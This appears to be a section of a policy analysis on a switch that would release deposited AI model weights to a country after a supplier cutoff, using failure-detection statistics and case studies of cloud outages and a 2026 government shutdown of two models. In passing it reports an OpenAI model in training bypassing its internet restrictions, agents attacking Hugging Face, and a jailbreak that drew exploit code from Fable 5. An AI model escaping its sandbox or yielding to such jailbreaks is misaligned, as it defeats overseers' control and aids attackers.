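A timeout produces a yes-or-no result. *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) proposed a detector that instead reports a level of suspicion, which rises the longer no heartbeat arrives. Whoever uses the detector decides what to do at each level. In the paper's example, a computer that assigns jobs to other computers first stops sending new ones to a computer whose heartbeats have stopped. At a higher level of suspicion it reassigns that computer's unfinished jobs, and at a higher level still it removes that computer from its list.

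A phi accrual failure detector fits a bell curve to the recent gaps between heartbeats and uses it to estimate the probability P that a gap would last longer than the current one has so far. The level of suspicion is φ = −log₁₀ P, so φ is 1 when P is 10% and 2 when P is 1%. Apache Pekko's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* describes a software implementation that sends a heartbeat every second by default.

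Custodians could use a scale like this to time each step between a missed heartbeat and a release. The beneficiary could prepare its machines at a middle level, before anyone commits to releasing the weights.

However, φ can make a harmless silence look like an almost certain crash. Hayashibara and colleagues sent about ten heartbeats a second from Switzerland to Japan for a week, nearly six million in all. Neither machine failed, but the network lost about 0.4% of the heartbeats, mostly in bursts, the longest of which lasted about two minutes. On a bell curve fitted to gaps of a tenth of a second, a two-minute silence is so improbable that φ would have risen far beyond any threshold they tested. The curve fits rare, long interruptions poorly, and those matter most for a switch.

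### Why the service stopped

A data centre can move work off a crashed server before anyone finds out why it crashed. The response is the same for a power cut and a software bug, although the cause may matter to the repair team.

A switch for weights must respond differently to different causes of an outage, so even a perfect failure detector could cause a false release. After a fire at the supplier's data centre, for example, the heartbeats stop, every test query fails and the country has no service. The detector would be right to report a failure, but if the custodians then released the weights, the release would be false, because nobody decided to cut the country off.

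The length of the silence is some evidence of its cause, because engineers repair most faults within hours, while a cutoff may last for months or years. The strength of this evidence depends on how often faults and cutoffs happen.

### From silence to a probability

Suppose a service has 20 outages a year, averaging 3 hours each, and one lasting cutoff every 20 years. Outage lengths follow an exponential distribution, so the share that last longer than t hours is e^(−t/3). The supplier sends a heartbeat every ten minutes, so the custodians notice any interruption quickly. These numbers are invented for illustration, and real outages may not follow this distribution.

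Over 1,000 years, this service would have 20,000 outages and 50 cutoffs. About 13.5% of the outages, or 2,707, would last longer than 6 hours, as would all 50 cutoffs. Of the 2,757 silences that reach 6 hours, about 2% would therefore be cutoffs. Fewer than 7 outages would last longer than 24 hours, so a silence that long would be about 88% likely to be a cutoff.

Waiting another day or two would bring the custodians near certainty only if technical failures almost never lasted that long. If one lasted longer than 72 hours once every 50 years, there would be 20 over the same 1,000 years, enough to change the result considerably.

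| Length of silence | Ordinary outages still running, per 1,000 years | Chance of a cutoff, ordinary outages only | Chance of a cutoff, with rare long failures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2,707 | 2% | 2% |
| 12 hours | 366 | 12% | 11% |
| 24 hours | 7 | 88% | 65% |
| 72 hours | Almost none | Almost 100% | 71% |

At 72 hours, the ordinary outages have ended, leaving 50 cutoffs and 20 long failures. The chance of a cutoff is 50 out of 70, or about 71%. That chance rises further only as the long failures end. If they last another two weeks on average, waiting one more week raises it to about 80%, and waiting about 18 more days raises it to 90%.

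The 71% figure depends on the ratio between the rates of two very rare events, and nobody has enough data to estimate either rate well. If cutoffs happened once every 100 years instead of every 20, the figure would fall to 33%, and if they happened once every 5 years, it would rise to 91%. The rates also change with circumstances, so a silence that begins a week after a government has threatened a cutoff is more likely to be caused by one than the same silence in a quiet year.

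The example also shows why φ is not the probability of a cutoff. Only about one in 19,000 gaps between heartbeats would last longer than 6 hours, which corresponds to a φ of about 4.3. In monitoring a machine, that value would indicate extreme suspicion of failure, yet the chance of a cutoff here is still about 2%. The detector measures how unusual the silence would be for a working service, but does not account for cutoffs also being very unusual.

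A 6-hour timeout would cause 2.7 false alarms a year. After the alarm, an ordinary outage would last another 3 hours on average, so a deliberation period of 66 more hours would let the custodians catch practically all of these mistakes, though it would mean a few emergency calls a year. Long failures would still outlast the deliberation period, and if the custodians always released the weights after 72 hours of silence, two in every seven releases would be false.

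### When to release

Whether 71% is enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability of a cutoff, L_false the loss from a false release, and L_missed the loss from a missed one. If the custodians release the weights, they are wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × L_false. If they keep the weights locked, the expected loss is p × L_missed. Releasing is better when

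p × L_missed > (1 − p) × L_false,

which is the same as

p > L_false / (L_false + L_missed).

If a false release and a missed release are equally bad, the custodians should release the weights when a cutoff is more than 50% likely. If a false release is nine times worse, the threshold rises to 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%, and 72 hours of silence is not enough to justify release. With L_missed set at 1 and L_false at 9, releasing the weights after 72 hours has an expected loss of about 2.6, compared with 0.7 for keeping them locked.

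The custodians would need other evidence to reach the threshold. After 72 hours, the odds of a cutoff are 50 to 20, or 2.5 to 1, and a 90% threshold requires odds of 9 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probability under a cutoff to its probability under a technical failure. The custodians therefore need evidence that is more than 3.6 times (9 / 2.5) as likely under a cutoff as under a technical failure.

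For example, they could check whether the service still works in neighbouring countries. Suppose it does in 80% of cutoffs but only 20% of long technical failures. If it works there, the odds of a cutoff rise fourfold to 10 to 1, or about 91%, which is just enough to justify release. If it is down everywhere, the probability falls to about 38%. This test can mislead, however, because a government order can stop a model for everyone, as one did in June 2026.

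A supplier's statement that engineers are repairing a fault would be weak evidence that an outage is accidental, because a supplier hiding a deliberate cutoff would send the same statement as an honest supplier with a real fault. A published government order to stop the service would be much stronger evidence of a cutoff, because it would almost never appear during a technical failure. Several news stories based on the same leak should count as one piece of evidence.

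The formula compares releasing the weights now with never releasing them. But the custodians can wait and decide again, so passing the threshold should not trigger a release automatically. If ordinary outages were the only faults, the probability of a cutoff would pass 90% after about 25 hours, but there would still be about a 5.5% chance that service would return in the next three hours. If a false release is nine times as harmful as a missed one, waiting those three hours avoids an expected loss of about half the total loss from a missed release. Three more hours without service would do far less harm, so the custodians should wait.

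### The cost of a false release

Nobody can recall released weights or keep their safeguards in place, so the supplier and the public would bear most of the harm from a false release. *Beyond the Binary* warns that misuse can begin almost immediately after a model becomes public. It acknowledges that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models by July 2025, but argues that this does not show they are safe, because later models will be more capable.

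Some of the harm shrinks with time, because openly published models catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of capabilities, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months. The lag can be longer on particular tasks. Open models trailed by about seven months on a test, included in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, of reasoning about photographs of partly assembled furniture.

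If the average lag stays near four months, a released model would lose much of its commercial value within half a year, because customers could get something similar for free. The extra danger would fall too, but a criminal could do permanent harm in those four months. The average is also weak evidence of the lag for the abilities that lead governments to restrict a model.

A release to the whole world would also bring some benefits, which the calculation should subtract from the loss. *Beyond the Binary* cites nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. It also notes that few studies examine what open advanced models contribute to the economy, so the size of these benefits is uncertain.

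Design choices can further reduce the harm from a false release. If sealed hosting under a renewable licence made a false release no worse than a missed one, the threshold would fall to 50%, and 24 hours of silence would be enough to meet it, even with the rare long failures included.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting harms the beneficiary. Government offices and companies that built their work around the model would lose access to it on the first day, and some could not switch quickly to another. The most urgent losses may come early, before users find a substitute. The country would suffer slower losses later if it stayed behind its competitors for months.

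A deliberation period adds to these losses only if the beneficiary would be ready to use the weights before the period ends. Three days of deliberation add no delay if its engineers need a week to set up the machines and start when the alarm sounds, but a country with everything ready would lose three days of service.

Better open models also reduce the loss from a missed release, since the country has a better substitute. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two losses, so it doesn't change if both fall by half. A shorter lag makes the decision less important but does not necessarily make release easier to justify.

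The supplier and the beneficiary would have to agree on the ratio before any dispute begins, but they have opposite interests. A supplier might claim that a false release would be 99 times worse, which would set the threshold at 99%. After 72 hours of silence, the custodians would then need evidence about 40 times more likely under a cutoff than under a failure. A beneficiary that considered the two losses equal would want a threshold of 50%, and in the example it would have the weights after one day.

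## Outages, safety pauses and retired models

If a switch released the weights to a beneficiary after one day of silence, a software bug might trigger it. Several large cloud and AI companies had long outages in 2025 and 2026, and their own reports show how long such outages last. Some of these outages could also have disabled the switch's heartbeats and tests.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

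Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and databases to other companies. Its largest region, in Northern Virginia, began to fail at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) reports that the disruption ended at 2:20 p.m. the next day, about 14 and a half hours later.

The fault was in software that updates DNS, the internet directory that translates names into machines' numerical addresses. One program regularly wrote new lists of addresses for DynamoDB, an AWS database, and three independent copies of a second program entered those lists in the directory. One copy checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but was then delayed so long that it replaced a newer list with its old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted the list now in use. This left the database with no address, and engineers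 had to repair the directory by hand.

Servers already running stayed healthy, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. Starting new servers was difficult or impossible for most of the outage. Some customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, had no working system until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, about 28 hours after the trouble began.

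Engineers restored the directory by 2:25 a.m., but a heartbeat-like check inside AWS kept failing. A management program has to check in with each physical server every few minutes to keep a lease on it. These checks needed DynamoDB, so leases had run out on servers that were working normally. When DynamoDB returned, the program had so many leases to renew that they expired again before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers did not restore the last leases until 5:28 a.m. A supplier's heartbeats could similarly keep failing for hours after its model was back in service, so the custodians need a way to manually accept proof that the model is running.

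AWS's support site failed, and customers could not open support cases until 2:40 a.m. The site had moved to another region as planned, but a component there gave wrong information about customers' accounts, which locked legitimate users out. AWS had prepared for that component failing to respond, but not for it giving wrong information. AWS does not discuss in its report whether its public status page was accurate.

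AWS engineers traced the outage to DNS within 50 minutes, but the company published its full explanation three days later, after the repair, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*. Custodians with a 24-hour timeout would have had to rely on whatever the supplier told them privately.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025, its network failed from 11:20 to about 14:30 UTC, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a change in database permissions, which caused a query to return duplicate entries. The duplicates doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors. The software that read the file normally used about 60 entries and could hold 200, and it crashed when the new file exceeded that limit.

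At first the network kept recovering and failing again, because Cloudflare produced a new file every five minutes that could be good or bad depending on which part of the database had run the query. The engineers thought this looked like an attack. Their suspicion grew when the company's status page, which ran entirely on other companies' equipment, coincidentally went down too. The team did not become confident of the real trigger until 13:37, about two hours after it started investigating. Custodians would know far less than Cloudflare's engineers and could easily mistake two simultaneous failures for a deliberate act.

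During the Cloudflare outage, email delivery continued and people already signed in through Cloudflare's login service kept their sessions, but most new logins failed. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) shows that a test request from outside received error code 500, the standard code for a server fault. Custodians should therefore record the type of reply they receive. A server error suggests a fault, while a notice that the account no longer has permission suggests a deliberate cutoff, although a supplier could return a server error for a deliberate cutoff too.

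A smaller Cloudflare outage on 5 December 2025, also the result of a configuration change, lasted about 25 minutes.

### OpenAI and DeepSeek

One of the longest AI outages with a published explanation lasted 15 hours and 24 minutes at OpenAI, from 11:36 p.m. Pacific time on 9 June 2025 until 3:00 p.m. the next day. According to OpenAI, a routine operating system update restarted a networking program on many of its AI servers, which erased their network routes and disconnected them. The repair took longer because the company had no emergency tool for reconnecting them quickly.

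Most requests still succeeded. Errors peaked at about 35% in ChatGPT and 25% in the API, the interface other companies' software uses to send requests. Whether this would have started a switch's countdown depends on the minimum service level in the agreement. A minimum of 80% successful API requests would have started it, but a minimum of 70% would not.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has had longer interruptions with less explanation. Republic World's *Here’s Why DeepSeek Chatbot Faced Its Longest Ever Outage* (2026) cites DeepSeek data showing consecutive day-long outages of the company's API in late January 2025. DeepSeek's chatbot was down for 7 hours and 13 minutes in March 2026. Mathrubhumi reported that the company's status page had marked the problem as resolved after two hours, but it came back, and the company gave no cause.

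Other status reports were also unreliable. OpenAI later wrote that service fully recovered from the June 2025 outage at 3:00 p.m. Pacific time, but a live update in IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025) still listed voice mode errors about half an hour later. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, a tracker that relies on users' reports, recorded a 24-minute outage on 20 August 2026. OpenAI acknowledged it 39 minutes after the reports began, when it was already over. The tracker counted 22 ChatGPT incidents in the year to 3 September 2026, averaging about an hour each. Custodians should therefore not treat a status page as evidence of service, or the absence of one as evidence of a cutoff.

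### When the switch fails with the service

Suppose a supplier runs its model in its own data centres, but sends its heartbeats from an AWS server in Northern Virginia and stores their serial numbers in DynamoDB. The custodians run their test programs in the same AWS region. During the AWS outage on 20 October 2025, the heartbeats would have stopped and the tests would have failed, while the model kept working for every user. In the reference design, two of the three sources of evidence would then have falsely indicated that service had stopped, which is enough to start the clock.

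Even a working backup sender in another region might not have helped, because it might have been unable to log in to the system that holds its signing key. Redshift customers worldwide could not run queries with their centrally managed accounts for about an hour and a half, because Redshift looked up those accounts' user groups in Northern Virginia. Some customers also could not sign in to AWS's control panel in other regions.

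An outage could also cut the custodians off from each other. The AWS failure stopped the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). Custodians who relied on Signal to discuss alarms would have needed another channel that day.

Using different cloud companies removes only some of these links. Two clouds may depend on the same DNS provider. The test programs may also rely on the same certificate authority, an organisation that issues the certificates computers use to confirm they have reached the right site. If that authority failed to renew the supplier's certificate, every custodian's program would reject the connection even though the model was working.

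Backups can also cause failures. AWS ran three copies of its DNS program so that the directory would survive the loss of one, and the outage began when two copies interfered with each other. Two heartbeat senders could interfere in the same way if a delayed one replaced a new heartbeat with an old one. Custodians can prevent this by ignoring any heartbeat with a lower serial number than the last one they accepted. They should also repeat their tests immediately before handing over their shares, in case service has returned.

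Automatic reactions to failed tests made the AWS outage worse. The company's load balancers, which spread requests across many servers, test those servers regularly and stop using any that fail. During the outage, healthy servers failed the tests because their network settings had not yet arrived, and the balancers removed them. Engineers brought them back by turning off automatic removal. AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity one balancer can remove after failed tests. A switch that releases weights can't have such a limit, because it releases either the whole model or nothing.

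An accidental outage can also affect some countries much more than others. OpenAI (2026) reported a disruption of less than two hours on 20 April 2026 that was worst in South America, India and Europe. A custodian who compared Indian test results with American ones that day could have seen the pattern a targeted cutoff would produce. Comparing countries is therefore more useful after a long interruption than in the first few hours.

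Having several suppliers reduces the risk of losing all service, but the suppliers can still fail together. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had outages. The first ChatGPT fault lasted about 34 minutes, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. SpaceXAI confirmed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", but nobody has confirmed a common cause. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several developers, also had problems and blamed them on the Grok and Claude outages, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. If an agreement allows the supplier to provide a rival's model as a backup, the custodians need to know which data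 centre that model runs in.

### Pauses for safety

Some interruptions are deliberate but not aimed at any customer. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use includes searching the web or executing code. Read literally, the announcement could have covered products that customers were paying for.

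Customers do not appear to have lost access to anything they already had during the September pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI resumed training and "internal inference" on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reported that the new security measures applied to research environments, which are separate from those that serve customers. OpenAI had also paused some work after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and it described the inference it stopped then as running "in research clusters". This evidence is indirect, since OpenAI does not appear to have said outright that the September pause left customers unaffected.

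OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so customers had to wait for it. A country that had been promised OpenAI's newest model might complain about the delay, but it would not have lost any existing service.

If the heartbeat came from the research computers instead of the ones that serve customers, the September pause would have outlasted even a seven-day timeout, though no customers lost access.

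A future pause could be harder to handle if a supplier discovered that a model already in use was dangerous and withdrew it from everyone. If the withdrawal outlasted the timeout and the deliberation period, the custodians would hand over a model that its own developer considered too dangerous to run. This could be the most harmful kind of false release.

Such stops may become more common as developers tighten their rules. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a new procedure for alerts during training and evaluation. Staff must pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

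An agreement could let the supplier suspend a model for safety if it withdrew the model from all its customers, including those in its own country. The supplier would have to show its evidence to technical experts chosen by the custodians and provide an older model in the meantime. A 30-day limit would have been more than enough for the September pause. But OpenAI made the end of that pause depend on fixing the gap and testing the repair, so it might refuse a fixed date. A government could also use the clause as a pretext for a cutoff. If it ordered the model stopped for everyone, the requirement to treat all customers alike would not expose the pretext.

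### Three timeouts applied to the same events

Developers also retire old models. Suppose a developer permanently withdraws a model, removing it from its chat app first and from its API six months later. A teacher who uses the app loses the model immediately, while a ministry whose software uses the API notices no change until the six months are over.

The table shows which timeout lengths would trigger an alarm in each case, assuming the beneficiary depends entirely on the affected service and heartbeats stop and restart with it.

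| Event | Length | 1 hour | 24 hours | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 25 minutes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | 1 hour 42 minutes | Yes | No | No |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 hours 10 minutes for the main failure | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek chatbot, March 2026 | 7 hours 13 minutes | Yes | No | No |
| AWS, October 2025 | 14.5 hours, or 28 for some Redshift customers | Yes | Only for those Redshift customers | No |
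| OpenAI, June 2025 | 15 hours 24 minutes, partial | Only if the agreement counts the shortfall as silence | No | No |
| OpenAI safety pause, September 2026 | 11 days, apparently research only | Only if heartbeats come from research | Only if heartbeats come from research | Only if heartbeats come from research |
| Retired model (invented case) | Permanent | Only if the agreement names that model | Only if the agreement names that model | Only if the agreement names that model |

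A one-hour timeout would have caused a false alarm in most of these outages, but each outage would have ended during a three-day deliberation period. A 24-hour timeout would have avoided nearly all the alarms, though DeepSeek's day-long API outages in January 2025 might have been another exception. None of the technical failures came close to seven days, but a timeout that long would also delay the response to a real cutoff by a week. These events cover less than two years and only a few companies, so they are weak evidence of how often a failure might last longer than a week.

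During a safety pause or after a model is retired, whether the switch releases the weights depends on what the heartbeat measures and what the supplier has promised. Changing the timeout doesn't help in either case.

### What counts as continued access

If the agreement promises one named model, the supplier has to keep that model running forever or break its promise. The countdown to release would also start whenever that model had a fault, even if similar models were available. International Business Times reported that, on 3 September 2026, some of Anthropic's more advanced models still had problems after most of the others had recovered.

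If a supplier promises only to keep some service running, it could withdraw its best models, leave a weak one running and truthfully report that service continued. In October 2025, ChatGPT's business and education customers had problems with features including search, agents and the coding tool Codex for about 21 hours, according to a status entry copied by IsDown. Under such a promise, the custodians would have to count a loss like this as normal service even if it lasted a year.

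Promising an equal model gives the most sensible results. The supplier can retire a model if it provides a replacement that is at least as capable, but it can't substitute a much weaker one. However, it is difficult to judge whether two models are equal. A new model may score higher on most tests but do worse at the one task a hospital built its software for.

The custodians should decide whether a replacement model is acceptable before the supplier withdraws the old one, so that they don't have to argue about it during an alarm. They could keep a list of approved models. To retire one, the supplier would propose a replacement, and the custodians would test it on tasks agreed with the beneficiary. Both models would then run side by side for, say, six months. The custodians would make the final decision, because the beneficiary might otherwise reject every replacement to keep an old model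 running.

A heartbeat would then be valid if at least one approved model handled the agreed volume of requests through each channel in the contract. In the invented case, removing the model from the chat app would not affect a government that had contracted only for the API, but one that had also contracted for the app would need an approved replacement there. The deposited weights would have to match an approved model.

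Holding back an unreleased model would not start the switch's countdown, because the model would not be on the list of covered models. A supplier could exploit this by selling its newer models to everyone else without adding them to the beneficiary's list. The agreement could prevent that by requiring the supplier to offer the beneficiary, within a fixed number of weeks, any model it sells to comparable customers at home.

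## The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a US government order took two Anthropic AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for more than 18 days, far longer than any of the technical outages described above. Nobody had deposited the weights under a dead-man switch, so the shutdown could not trigger a release. But it is the closest real event to the cutoff that such a switch would have to respond to, and its dates are known well enough to test the reference design.

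### From the order to the return of service

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

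At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. The requirement would last "until further notice", and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

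Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. By midnight neither was available anywhere, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. The company's other models kept running.

After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick sent another letter on 26 June. It dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for named American companies and government agencies, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the text quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted that the letter did not mention Fable 5, though people close to the talks expected its release to follow.

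The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported shortly after noon Eastern time on 1 July that Fable 5 had returned worldwide. By then, users had been without it for about 18 and a half days, counting from midnight on 12 June. Some foreign users of Mythos 5 may have waited longer, because on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other US and foreign Glasswing partners.

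### The reported way round the safeguards

Lutnick's first letter cited a risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The alarm had started when Amazon researchers used a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

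Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could also write the attack demonstration. These are the company's own tests of a finding about its own product, but more than 80 outside cybersecurity executives and experts supported it by asking the government to lift the restrictions.

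The two sides also disagreed about what happened before the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and the company refused. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports Anthropic's version, in which officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details and never genuinely asked it to cooperate. Custodians would have had no way to decide between these accounts.

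Anthropic disputed the danger but trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and blocks harmful ones. The classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. 9to5Mac reported that, in return for the end of the controls, the company agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on how it releases future models.

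### The switch on the June calendar

Suppose a European country had a guarantee of access to Fable 5, Anthropic had deposited the weights on launch day, and the heartbeats depended on that model. These assumptions are generous, because Fable 5 was three days old when it went offline, and custodians following the approval procedure described earlier would still have been testing it. If they had already accepted one of Anthropic's older models as good enough, no heartbeat would have stopped.

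The table shows when each timeout would have expired and when the custodians would have released the weights after deliberation periods of different lengths. Each date means midnight at the end of that day.

| Timeout | Alarm | Release after 3 days' deliberation | Release after 7 days' deliberation | Release after 14 days' deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 13 June | 16 June | 20 June | 27 June |
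| 7 days | 19 June | 22 June | 26 June | None, service back |
| 14 days | 26 June | 29 June | None, service back | None, service back |
| 30 days | None, service back | – | – | – |

Timeouts of 24 hours, 7 days and 14 days would all have expired before access returned. A deliberation period would have prevented release only if the timeout and deliberation together lasted more than 18 and a half days. With a 14-day timeout and three days of deliberation, the custodians would have released the weights on the night of 29 June, the day before the government lifted the controls.

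Anthropic announced on the first evening that the model was off because of a government order, so it could not have used the deliberation period to show that service continued. The custodians would have known the cause within hours, and by waiting longer they could have learned only how long the cutoff would last.

An early release would have helped the country less than the dates suggest, because the country would have needed time to set up the model. If its engineers had started work at the alarm and needed a week, a 24-hour timeout with three days of deliberation would have given it a working copy by the end of 20 June, 10 and a half days before the service came back. With a 7-day timeout, the lead would have been four and a half days. With a 14-day timeout, the copy would not have been ready until 3 July, after the service had returned.

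### Whose access the heartbeat measures

A heartbeat signal tied to Fable 5 would have stopped, but only because Anthropic could not distinguish foreigners from Americans. If the signal had instead tracked Anthropic's general uptime, it would have continued through the shutdown because the company's other models stayed available.

If Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners, Fable 5 would have kept running on the same machines for its American customers. A signed report that the model was up and making few errors would have been true, but the beneficiary's receipts would have stopped. The custodians would have had to use their test queries to decide whether service had stopped.

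Those queries could easily have given the wrong answer, because the June order depended on nationality as well as place. If it was a ban on foreign nationals, as Anthropic described it, an American living in Paris could have kept using Fable 5, and a custodian who tested through that person's account would have reported normal service in France. The letter's wording about "any destination worldwide" might have ruled this out, but a supplier would have had to decide which reading to follow. After 26 June, a French employee of a listed American company could use Mythos 5 while the French government could not. Custodians therefore have to test through accounts that belong to the ministries, companies and citizens the agreement protects.

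The next supplier to receive such an order may be better at telling American users from foreign ones. Anthropic did not separate them, so the cutoff was obvious and American customers, who presumably had more influence in Washington than foreign ones, lost the models too. A cutoff that spared Americans would be harder to detect and might last longer.

### The case for release

The order was a deliberate act of government aimed at foreigners. It came without public warning and had no end date. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria he would use to restore access, how long the decision would take and who would make it. Representative Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration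 Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A foreign government would have known even less. By the fourteenth day, it would have known only that selected American organisations had Mythos 5 back and that its own access had not been restored.

The loss also stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Countries that had lost a tool for finding flaws in their own networks could still be attacked before the talks finished.

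The security argument looked weak, and there were political reasons to doubt it. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. A guarantee of access that lapses whenever the supplier's government cites national security would be worth little, because any government can cite it. If the custodians had done nothing in June, other governments would have learned that they could suspend an ally's access for weeks without consequence.

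### The case against release

Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for the order from an export lawyer's point of view: if officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. That argument took less than three weeks, after which access returned. A country that received the weights on 22 June would have gained a permanent copy of the model in response to a suspension that ended about eight days later.

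Released weights would also have been more dangerous than the service the government had stopped. Anyone running the weights on their own machines could leave out the classifiers that guard Fable 5 and train away the model's own refusals. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, the result would probably have been close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's best argument in June, that the jailbreak had exposed none of these abilities, would not have applied to a release that could have exposed them all.

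Anthropic also could not have added its new classifier to a copy on a foreign government's machines. A release during the talks might have persuaded Washington to keep the controls, which would have left the country with one ageing model and no service.

The June order counts as a cutoff here because the term includes deliberate suspensions. The custodians would therefore have followed the agreement by releasing the weights, and this would not have counted as a false release. It would still have been a bad outcome, because the country would have gained at most a week or two of use from a model that could do lasting harm. The agreement's definition of a cutoff is too broad if it treats an 18-day suspension like a permanent ban.

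### Telling a short cutoff from a lasting one

On the day an order arrives, a short suspension and a permanent ban may look identical, so the custodians have only the passing of time and whatever they can learn about the talks. A simple calculation shows how slowly time alone answers the question. Suppose half of all cutoffs are permanent and the other half last two weeks on average, with lengths that follow the same exponential pattern as the ordinary outages in the earlier example. After t days, the share of temporary cutoffs still in force is e^(−t/14), so the chance that the cutoff is permanent is

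1 / (1 + e^(−t/14)).

The probability that the cutoff is permanent is 50% at the start, 62% after 7 days and 73% after 14. If releasing the weights during a temporary cutoff does nine times as much harm as withholding them in a permanent one, the threshold for release is again 90%, and the custodians would reach it after 31 days. If only a fifth of cutoffs are permanent, they would reach it after 50 days. Both starting shares are guesses, and the June shutdown is only one case, so it is weak evidence for the right share. The calculations still suggest that a timeout chosen to outlast technical faults is much too short for a political dispute.

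However, a long waiting period would invite abuse. With a 30-day limit, a government could suspend access for 29 days, restore it for a weekend and suspend it again. The agreement could prevent this by adding up the days of suspension in a year. The 18 and a half days in June would then count towards the limit if a second order came in September.

By 29 June the custodians would also have known that the government had begun to ease the controls and that people close to the negotiations expected Fable 5 to return. They could reasonably have extended the deliberation period by a week. But a government could prolong negotiations to delay a release, so the agreement would need to limit the number of extensions.

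The safety exception suggested earlier for a supplier's own pauses would not have clearly resolved the June case. Anthropic met two of the exception's conditions for Fable 5 by treating all customers alike and keeping its older models running. It could not have met the condition of showing its evidence to experts, because on 12 June it had received only a verbal account of the flaw and did not believe the flaw justified the suspension. For Mythos 5, equal treatment ended on 26 June, when American organisations regained access and foreign ones did not. An exception for government orders would have to require evidence from the government, which might refuse to share it.

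Sealed hosting would suit a temporary cutoff better than handing over the weights, because the custodians could let the licence lapse once the service returned. With sealed hosting, the country might have had a working model within days in June, and it would have had no copy of the weights in July.

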